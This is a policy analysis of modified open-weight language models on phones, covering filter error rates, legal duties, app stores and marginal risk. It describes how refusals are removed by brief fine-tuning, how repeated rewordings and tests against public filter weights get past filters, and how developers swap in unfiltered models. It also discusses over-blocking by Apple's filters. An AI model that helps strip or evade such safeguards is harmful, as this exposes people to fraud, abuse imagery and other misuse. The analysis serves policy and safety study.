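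### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 11 for each harmful one it blocks.

The ratio gets worse if harmful requests are rarer, as they may well be for a phone's built-in model, which people mostly use for everyday tasks such as summarizing messages. Someone who makes ten harmless requests a day would get a false block about every ten days.

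A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the filter then catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, it blocks only 1.4 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. But it misses 30 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 10. The right balance depends on the app. A homework helper for children might accept more false blocks than a news reader, whose users expect it to summarize reports of wars and crimes.

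The figures also make the filter look stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven will. Failed attempts carry no penalty if nobody is notified of them. When the filter's weights are public, a person can also test rewordings on a copy of the filter before using them.

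### Filters that an app can leave out

A filter can protect users from a model whose refusals have weakened by accident, or stop a child from getting an answer meant for adults. It can do this only where the phone's maker or the app's author wants it, and the author of an app that includes open weights can leave the filter out.

Too many false blocks can lead even well-meaning developers to avoid a filter. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer described testing an app with a personal journal that mentioned a violent crime against a friend. Apple's guardrails blocked the text, and the developer considered switching to a downloaded model whenever that happened. Apple's 2026 framework makes this easier by letting other local models use the same programming interface. The downloaded model would handle the requests that Apple's filter had blocked, with no filter unless the developer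 added one.

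## Who is responsible for a modified local copy

When an app developer replaces a phone's filtered system model with a downloaded one, the safeguards depend on people who may never have dealt with one another. For example, Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4 E2B. A hobbyist might train away the refusals and upload the result to Hugging Face, where someone else might compress it. An app author might write a chat app that can load any model file, and an app store might distribute it. A user could then download the compressed model and run it in the app with the phone offline.

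| Participant | What they can know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | How the released model behaves; which altered copies are public | The release itself, but nothing after the download |
| Person who modifies the model | What they changed and why | Publication of the altered copy |
| Hosting site | The files, their descriptions, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | Further downloads from its own site |
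| App author | Which models the app suggests or accepts | Loading of unapproved files; unfiltered answers |
| App store | The app's stated purpose, its behavior during review, complaints | Distribution of the app through that store |
| Phone maker | Which apps its store has installed | An app on its phones, but not the same weights on a laptop |
| User | Every request and answer | The harmful use |

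Only the user and the hobbyist who modified the model are sure to know that its refusals are gone, and the hobbyist often uses a pseudonym. Google and the app author can be identified, but they may not know that this copy exists.

### What a license can do

Before Gemma 4, Google set conditions on how people could use its Gemma models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which still cover those earlier models, require anyone who passes on a copy to bind the next recipient to the same use restrictions. Anyone who changes the files must mark them as modified. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids uses such as phishing, malware, harassment, sexually explicit content and attempts to get around safety filters. If someone breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and that person must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise".

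Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license has no such restrictions. It lets people use, alter and redistribute the model for any purpose, provided they pass on the license and existing notices and mark the files they changed. McCullough says this gives autonomy and legal clarity to developers, who no longer have to work through Google's own terms of service.

The change in terms removes less protection than it might seem to, because Google has no way to enforce such terms on an offline phone. People published copies of Gemma 3 with the refusals removed even while the old terms applied.

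Once a breach becomes public, a use restriction still gives the model's developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a copy, or to sue a company that sells a phishing service built on the model. It may also deter businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. It does little against an anonymous user, and law-abiding developers who build on the model carry most of the burden, since they have to pass the terms on to their own customers and keep up with any changes Google makes.

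Restrictions work better when Google runs the model. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which personal projects the rules allowed. The reply was that Google's API terms and use policy applied because the requests went through Google's service rather than to downloaded weights. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations in its own products, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

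### EU duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it interprets these duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

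A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider has to

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give app developers information about the model's abilities and limits,
- follow a policy for complying with copyright law,
- publish a summary of the training content, and
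- appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and need no representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and choose a license that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The license may include safety restrictions if they are proportionate and objective. Gemma 4 appears to meet these conditions. The earlier Gemma terms are more doubtful because they forbid broad categories such as spam and sexually explicit content.

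The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if they release the weights. For other general-purpose models, the duties concern information and copyright. They do not require a provider to train a model to refuse harmful requests, or to check whether it still refuses after being modified.

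Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads a new model to a public repository, the developer, not the hosting site, is the provider. A developer who builds E2B into an app may become the provider of an AI system, with separate duties that depend on the app's purpose, while Google remains the provider of the model.

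### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests a numerical test for this:

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

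A common estimate of the computation that training requires is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes E2B on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each in three passes, or 7.5 million tokens in total. Counting all 5 billion weights, this takes about 6 × 5 billion × 7.5 million, or 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/150,000 of the threshold. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with 100 harmful examples. Training on that many, at the same length and number of passes, would take 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than one seven-millionth of the threshold. The hobbyist would have to train E2B on about 1.1 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

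A compressed copy is usually even further below the threshold. Simple rounding involves no training, and even 100 operations for each of E2B's weights would total only 5 × 10¹¹ operations. Some compression methods train the model further, but training on 10 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1% of the threshold. The test doesn't apply when a provider compresses its own model, as Google did for the mobile versions of Gemma 4. The Commission treats the result as the same model, so the provider's existing duties cover it.

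Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the changes that remove safeguards are among those that need the least computation. The guidelines leave some room to cover these changes, since the one-third test is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk can in principle be enough to make someone a provider. But the European Commission also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it expects the test to exclude most fine-tuning.

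However, a lower threshold would not do much for safety. The hobbyist would have to document only the modification, and releasing it as open source would remove even that duty. The hobbyist would then need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data, and could provide both while publishing a model that refuses no requests. The act also counts a model as available on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a hobbyist who isn't acting commercially might have no duties at all.

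### The EU ban on systems that make abuse images

One newer EU rule does depend on safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It matters mainly for image and video generators, since Gemma 4 answers in text.

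The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such material. It also covers systems with other purposes if this output is foreseeable, can be reproduced "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The regulation gives refusal training, filters and data cleaning as examples of such measures. If people get around them, the provider must respond reasonably, and what is reasonable depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

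A developer whose safeguards hold until someone retrains the model therefore seems fairly safe from the ban. A company that sells a version retrained to undress people in photographs clearly violates it. An app that loads any model file is harder to judge. Choosing a file from a list is hardly a technical modification, so the app's author might have to show that the app itself has adequate safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

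The ban also forbids organizations and professionals from using a system for this purpose. It does not cover a private person's non-professional use, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes such use. Criminal law still applies to that person.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading. Enforcement will take time, even against services that anyone can find. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarizes a Politico report, says nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible when the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires.

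People harmed by a modified model may also have a claim to compensation. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make those who deploy modified models liable. The directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an app containing a modified model could therefore owe compensation, while the hobbyist who modified the model might not.

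### The UK, the United States and China

The UK's approach to abuse images depends on what a tool is for and has no computing threshold. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes programs and other electronic information, so a small adapter file could fall under it.

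Because possession is enough, this offence can apply to someone who uses a model only offline. If the police find such a tool on a seized phone, they don't need a provider's records of what the owner asked it. The offence does not cover an ordinary image model just because someone could misuse it. It also wouldn't normally cover a general-purpose text model with its refusals removed.

US federal policy has favored open weights. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which Toh and Jain cite, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models but left the decision to them.

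Some American laws apply to particular parts of the chain. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers publication rather than the model or the phone. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires safety measures from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 1,000 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. A small phone model would be far below California's threshold.

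China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services generate. If a provider finds that someone is using the service illegally, it must act against that user, keep records and report to the authorities. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese companies have published many of the open models that people run on phones, but these duties do not apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy abroad.

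### App stores and hosting sites

Google Play's policy on AI-generated content makes app developers responsible for preventing their apps from generating prohibited material, such as content that exploits children or deceives people. Apps must let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple's App Review Guidelines ban offensive and pornographic material. For chatbots and other software that an app offers but that is not built into it, the guidelines also require filtering, a way to report content and the ability to block abusive users.

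App store rules are hard to apply to apps that load a model of the user's choice. PocketPal AI, which lets people download models from Hugging Face and run them on their phones, has been available in both the App Store and Google Play. A reviewer can test such an app with the models its developer suggests, but not with every file users might load later. A report button helps when an app's output offends the user, but someone who loaded an altered model to get forbidden answers has no reason to report them.

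The app's developer can do more than the store. The app could accept only known files, identified by their digital fingerprints, or pass every answer through a guard model. Either measure would protect users who choose an altered copy by mistake, but would make the app less useful to researchers and to people who want to run their own fine-tuned models. Users who object can switch to another app, and on Android they can install one from outside the store.

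Hugging Face sees the altered model itself, which app stores usually don't. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a page that compares several platforms' rules, quotes Hugging Face's terms. They allow immediate action against content that clearly violates the site's content policy or the law, such as content designed to disrupt or damage. This works best when the publisher states a harmful purpose in the model's description. It is harder to apply to a model described only as "uncensored", because that word doesn't specify a use and security researchers also want such models for testing.

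In practice, Hugging Face does not delete a model just because its refusals have been removed, as the thousands of openly labeled copies in the 10a Labs census show. A stricter policy could hide those copies from casual users, but it would also encourage publishers to describe their changes less honestly, making altered models harder for app authors to identify and avoid.

### Tiered access and the case against restriction

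The rules described so far mostly apply after someone has released a model. Toh and Jain propose deciding before release who may have access to it, based on three tiers. Tier 1 covers less capable models for learning, which would remain open to anonymous users. Tier 2 covers models for research and business, and would require registration, identity checks and usage records that get stricter as models become more capable. Tier 3 covers the most capable models, which would be available only to vetted organizations, and nobody could publish their weights.

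Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. These bodies would consider a system's capability, autonomy, intended use and safety record, and how serious mistakes in its field could be. They would put the system in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates.

If capability were the only criterion, E2B would probably belong in Tier 1, and the proposal would not interfere with copies on phones. Two of the other criteria complicate this. One is how independently a system acts, which depends largely on the software around the model. The same weights can be used to read a timetable in one app and to operate the whole phone in another, and an institute that assigns a tier to the weights cannot know which apps will load them.

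The safety criterion is even harder to apply to open weights. It depends partly on whether a model's safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning. If they don't, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. All 21 models in the TamperBench study became highly compliant with harmful requests after tampering. Taken literally, this criterion would restrict all of them, including small models of the kind Toh and Jain want students to have. Toh and Jain argue elsewhere that a weak model can do only limited harm without safeguards, so they would probably have to let low capability outweigh a failed tampering test.

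Gomes argues that restricting open weights can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. For many other countries, adapting a published model is the most realistic way to control their own AI. Gomes expects that without this option, people would use unofficial copies, depend on foreign cloud services, or turn to developers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people were doing.

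The evidence for this comes mainly from other kinds of restriction. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example is directly comparable, because the first involves chips rather than weights and the second involves public tools, many of which run on servers where a provider can monitor them. A stronger point in Gomes's favor is that anyone can copy weights across a border in minutes, and companies in several countries already publish capable models for phones.

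Toh and Jain argue that only the most capable models need restricting, because their irreversible release could do the most damage. They also want an international body to set common tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force sets standards for internet protocols. But internet standards are voluntary, and if one developer outside the system published a similarly capable model, people everywhere could download it.

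Gomes proposes regulating the hardware instead. Chips would record and verify training runs and limit the computing power available to unverified runs. An international agency with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This might work for large data centers, but it is poorly suited to modified phone models because removing a small model's refusals can take minutes on a single processor, and existing processors would keep working without the new controls. If phones had to verify the models they run, their owners would also lose some of the privacy that makes local models attractive. Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties.

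A system limited to the most capable models would still have to keep up with small ones. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, E2B performs roughly as well as the much larger Gemma 3 27B. Toh and Jain recognize that training computation predicts capability less reliably as methods improve, and would give more weight to direct tests of dangerous abilities. An institute would have to run those tests on each new generation of phone models before release.

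## How much risk a local, unmonitored copy adds

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it

A modified model on a phone can give someone a dangerous answer and still add almost no risk, if that person could have found the same answer with a search engine or a laptop. The argument that such copies make the world more dangerous therefore needs four premises:

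1. Models small enough for a phone are capable enough to help with serious harm.
2. People can remove those models' safeguards.
3. Usage monitoring would have stopped some of the harm.
4. The user had no equally good alternative.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a modified local model for help with a crime, and the model is good enough to help 300 of them. A provider's monitoring would have blocked 60 of the 300, but 45 of those would have switched to another tool that worked as well. The local copy therefore adds 15 crimes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, which surely differ between fraud, abuse images and biological weapons.

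### How far phone models trail the best ones

The most quoted estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones concern models far too large for a phone. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months that summer, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

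Models that fit on consumer hardware are further behind. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months. The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

The best evidence for phones is Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), which tested models compressed to 4 bits or fewer that fit in 8 GB of memory. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In Epoch AI's data, a closed model first reached that score in February 2025, 18 months before the phone tests. The lag is about a year if measured to the release of the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026. A smaller model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, scored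 67%, which closed models had passed 20 months before the phone tests. These comparisons are rough because the two organizations ran their tests differently.

In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that Gemma 4 E4B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. That estimate relies on one old coding test.

| Models | Estimated lag behind the best closed models | Basis |
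|---|---|---|
| Large open models, overall | 4 months | Epoch AI's index, 2026 |
| Large open models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI and Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Models on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months | Epoch AI, data to August 2025 |
| Phone models, science questions | About 12–20 months | Artificial Analysis' scores matched to Epoch AI's dates |
| Phone models, coding | 23 months | Tunguz, one old test |

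Phone models are also much weaker in some respects than these lags suggest. The best phone model answered only 15% of questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall. When two versions of Qwen3.5 9B didn't know an answer, they usually guessed, declining to answer only 24% and 1% of the time. Small models score close to zero on long, multi-step tasks. They are also slow. The average score of Qwen3.5 9B's reasoning version fell from 61 to 14 when it had to finish each answer within a minute on an iPhone 17 Pro.

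*Beyond Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that small models are already good enough for most personal-assistant work, such as scheduling and summarizing, but finds a substantial gap in open-ended scientific reasoning and deep knowledge of the world. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) also found that difficult requests in engineering and the sciences more often needed a frontier model, even though the study's local models included gpt-oss-120b, which is far too large for a phone's memory.

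Many serious harms don't require a very capable model. Phone models can write fluent, friendly messages in a victim's language for a fraudster, or help a stalker sound like someone else. Attacking a company network is far harder. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. Phone-sized models are therefore probably not yet capable of attacks that require expert knowledge or long independent work.

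### What removing the safeguards releases

Strong evidence shows that people can remove safeguards. All 21 models in TamperBench, including those small enough for a phone, became highly compliant after tampering. However, removing a weak model's refusals may not release much dangerous ability.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much it releases. It defines

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with

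The safety gap is the increase in this number after someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a large model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests, for a score of 0.07. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.67 and the gap is 0.60. A small model with 40% accuracy and the same compliance rates would go from 0.04 to 0.38, a gap of 0.34.

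In tests of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the gap was wider for larger models. The measure probably overstates the danger of small models because its questions are multiple-choice. A model that guessed at random among four options and complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24.

The risk also depends on who modifies the copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. The last three groups have better hardware, so phones are most likely to matter for ordinary users, who rely on copies that others have altered.

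### How much harm monitoring would have stopped

Providers have published many cases in which they noticed misuse and closed accounts, so monitoring clearly stops some misuse, but how much is unknown. For example, OpenAI's model refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead anyway. A determined user who is banned can also switch to a local model, in which case the ban only delays the harm.

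Companies other than the AI provider can also notice misuse. A scam message still has to pass through a phone network, an email service or a social media platform, and the victim's payment goes through a bank. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. The loss of AI monitoring matters most when no other company has a chance to notice, as when someone makes abuse images and never shares them.

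Local use also makes investigations harder. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted service can attach watermarks or other labels to what it generates, while someone who runs a model locally can leave them out. Platforms and the police then have more trouble recognizing a fake and tracing its source.

### Which alternatives count

Developers of open models often argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared it with other open models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it did not significantly advance hazardous biological ability among open models, since Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had reached a similar level. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that versions OpenAI had deliberately trained for misuse performed about as well on an outside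 organization's biology tests as OpenAI's closed o3 model, and 3 to 5 points better than the open DeepSeek R1.

Others have since included gpt-oss-120b in their baselines. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta found that its open coding model performed no better on biology and chemistry than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models, and concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a newer model, with 12 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and rates Beam's effect on the risk from biological weapons as limited.

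Comparing each new model with existing ones is reasonable, but the baseline rises with every release. If each new model were 2% more capable than the last, no developer would consider its contribution significant, yet 20 releases would add up to an increase of 49%. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way, and note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Their framework has some credibility as a concession, because Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind it, publishes leading open models.

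How much risk a local copy on a phone adds depends on what else its user could use. Someone with a good laptop can run a larger modified model than a phone can hold. Someone with only a phone can visit a website that runs a modified model on its own servers, but the website's operator can see the requests and perhaps the payment details, so the website is a worse option for a person who wants secrecy.

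### Cybercrime

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* documents criminals' interest in modified models. Of the 188 web-based AI applications the researchers examined, 52 used models without the usual restrictions. The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. Forum users mostly used the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. One of the web applications, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

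This is good evidence of demand, but it does not measure how much crime the models caused. The study's download figures are also a poor guide to criminal use, because many developers use the most popular model it counted for ordinary purposes. That model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a pretrained model with no built-in moderation and had over 19 million downloads.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. AI made familiar methods faster, cheaper and more persistent. The center said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Resold access gives attackers another way to avoid being identified by a provider, which weakens the case that local copies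 are essential to them.

In polls from June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The second poll was probably too early to capture much of the rise that the British center described, and polls of individuals provide little information about attacks on companies.

None of these cases is known to have involved a model running on a phone. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

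### Abuse images

The argument that local copies add risk is strongest for child sexual abuse images. These come from image generators, not from models like Gemma 4 that answer in text. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images, citing a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed. In January 2026 the foundation said it had found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That count includes videos from both local and hosted generators, without separating them.

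All four premises fit this case fairly well. An image generator only has to produce a convincing picture, which doesn't require expert knowledge or a long plan. One person can train a generator on abusive material and share the result with many others. A hosted service could block the request and report the user. Someone who wants the images for private use may never send them through a service that would detect them.

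The main objection is that people can already do all this on an ordinary computer with a graphics card, which generates images faster than a phone. Recent phones can run image generators, but the published figures do not identify cases in which an offender used a phone. The UK's proposed offence of possessing such a tool would apply whatever device it was on.

### Biology

AI models can help beginners answer dangerous biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had access to AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Overall accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, accuracy was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and on a test about human pathogens it was 41.3% and 10.4%. This comparison comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, because most people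 already have the internet.

However, the questions were answered at a computer, and laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and typically small or short.

A phone model may not help a beginner as much as a larger model would. Small models are especially poor at recalling obscure facts, and a beginner would struggle to notice a confident error. The safety gap results also suggest less risk, since removing a smaller model's refusals releases less dangerous ability. But those results are for models from 2024, and recent evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on much larger models. Testing modified phone models, with and without scientific papers in the prompt, would be more informative than extrapolating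 from either set of results.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. If phone models continue to trail by one to two years, they will soon match those models on some tests, though not necessarily in knowledge relevant to biological weapons. None of this research describes an actual attack, with a phone or any other device.

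### The same model on a phone, a laptop and a server

Comparing the same modified model on a phone, a laptop and a rented server isolates what the phone adds. The file is identical on all three, so the model contains the same knowledge and refuses the same requests.

| | Phone | Laptop | Rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who else can see the use | Nobody, if the app sends nothing | Nobody, if the program sends nothing | The host has an account and payment record |
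| Larger models available | A few | More | Nearly all open models |
| Long, heavy use | Limited by heat and battery | Possible when plugged in | Easy |
| Camera and microphone | Always at hand | Present but awkward | Only through another device |

A phone is the least useful of the three for causing harm on a large scale. Suppose a fraudster wants 1,000 different messages of 200 tokens each. The phone version of Bonsai 27B writes about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone, so it would need about five hours, even if the phone never slowed down to cool off. The same model file would take about 32 minutes on a data-center processor writing one message at a time, and much less if it wrote many at once.

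The difference is greater for automated hacking. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. A phone would take about 19 hours to read that many tokens at 1,473 per second, the speed Dong and Jiang measured for a model with 4 billion weights. It would take about three weeks to write them at 55 per second, a speed Artificial Analysis gives for an iPhone 17 Pro. AISI estimates that a run of that length costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both far more capable than any model that fits on a phone.

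Like a phone, a laptop can run a model offline and without a provider monitoring it. The phone's camera is more distinctive, because someone could photograph a lock, a machine or a confidential document and ask about it on the spot. But the same person could usually take the photograph and ask a model on a laptop later, and image understanding is one of the abilities that extreme compression damages most.

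Phones add risk mainly because they could bring modified models to people who would never have sought one out, including teenagers. Many people own a phone but no computer, and an app is easier to install than a program for running models on a laptop. The added harm is then more likely to be harassment, cruelty and petty fraud than a sophisticated attack. A phone is also easier to carry and hide than a laptop, although the police can seize it and may find the model and its history.

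### Private questions

A comparison of risks should count the benefits of local models as carefully as the harms. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* lists four reasons to run a model on the device: quicker responses, privacy, lower cost and use without a connection. Apple's and Google's closed system models offer all four to people whose phones support them. An open-weight model also lets people change it and use it independently of the company that made it.

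Privacy matters most when people could be harmed if others learned what they asked. Someone might want to understand an HIV test result, ask how a medicine interacts with an illegal drug, or find out what to do about an expired visa. With a local model, that person can photograph a hospital letter or an eviction notice and ask about it without sending it to a company. No company's server stores the conversation, so hackers can't steal it from there and a court can't order the company to hand it over. A doctor or lawyer can also use a local model to summarize a client's documents without passing them to another company.

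An abusive partner, a thief or a border officer who unlocks a phone can read an app's saved conversations, and so can malware. The alliance's article therefore overstates the privacy of local data when it says that data which never leaves a device "can't be breached". A cautious user needs an app that keeps no history, as well as a model that runs locally.

Accuracy is a bigger limitation. Gemma 4 E2B does so poorly on difficult medical questions that relying on it for a diagnosis would be reckless. It could still help explain the terms in a letter or prepare questions for a doctor. For these uses, a model that declines to answer instead of guessing may be better than one with higher scores. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79% on Artificial Analysis' measure of avoiding wrong guesses, far above the two versions of Qwen3.5 9B.

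Weaker refusals can help people with sensitive but legitimate questions. Apple's filters and models have blocked health questions, journal entries about violence and an app meant to help people in a crisis. A person who has been assaulted may prefer a modified model that will discuss what happened, even though the same change could let someone else get harmful advice.

### Use without a connection

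A local model works without a network connection, for example on a plane or after a storm has cut off service. It can translate a sign, read a label aloud to a blind person or explain first-aid instructions that the user has saved. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), by the developer of a family of phone-sized models, also mentions speech interfaces and searches through a user's own documents.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of farmers in rural Kenya using a maize-growing model trained on local soils, pests and weather. The need is real, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A model that needs no subscription, and no mobile data after the download, would remove two of the obstacles to using AI.

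Battery life should be manageable. For a model with 8 billion weights answering a very short prompt, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* gives a figure of 0.4 seconds at 7 watts, which is less than 0.001 watt-hours. A 20-second answer at the same power would use about 0.04 watt-hours, so a phone with a 15 watt-hour battery could produce fewer than 400 of them on one charge, which is still plenty for a day in the fields.

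The cost of the phone is harder to avoid. In Artificial Analysis's tests on an iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B needed 2.3 GB of memory and scored 63 on average. The much smaller LFM2.5-230M answered almost nine times as fast but scored only 27. People with the cheapest phones, who often have the worst internet connections, would get the weakest models.

### Independence from a provider or a government

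A company can change a hosted model overnight, raise its price, retire it or stop serving a country. Open models give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw, which AISI counts as a real benefit. A clinic that has tested one version for translating patients' questions can keep using that version. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and that security teams can run them on their own systems when responding to an attack.

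For countries without data centers suitable for advanced AI, the main alternative to running smaller open models is to send their citizens' data to foreign providers, as Gomes points out. Open weights don't completely remove these countries' dependence on others, because someone else still has to train the next model.

A local copy can give its user some protection from a government. A journalist can translate leaked documents without creating a record that the authorities could demand from a provider, and a model already on a phone keeps working when a government blocks foreign chatbots. The government can still order app stores to remove the app, search phones at checkpoints or punish people for having it.

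The model may also reflect a government's wishes. Chinese models often avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about those subjects and published the result. It could do so because the weights were public and nothing prevented it from changing what the model refused.
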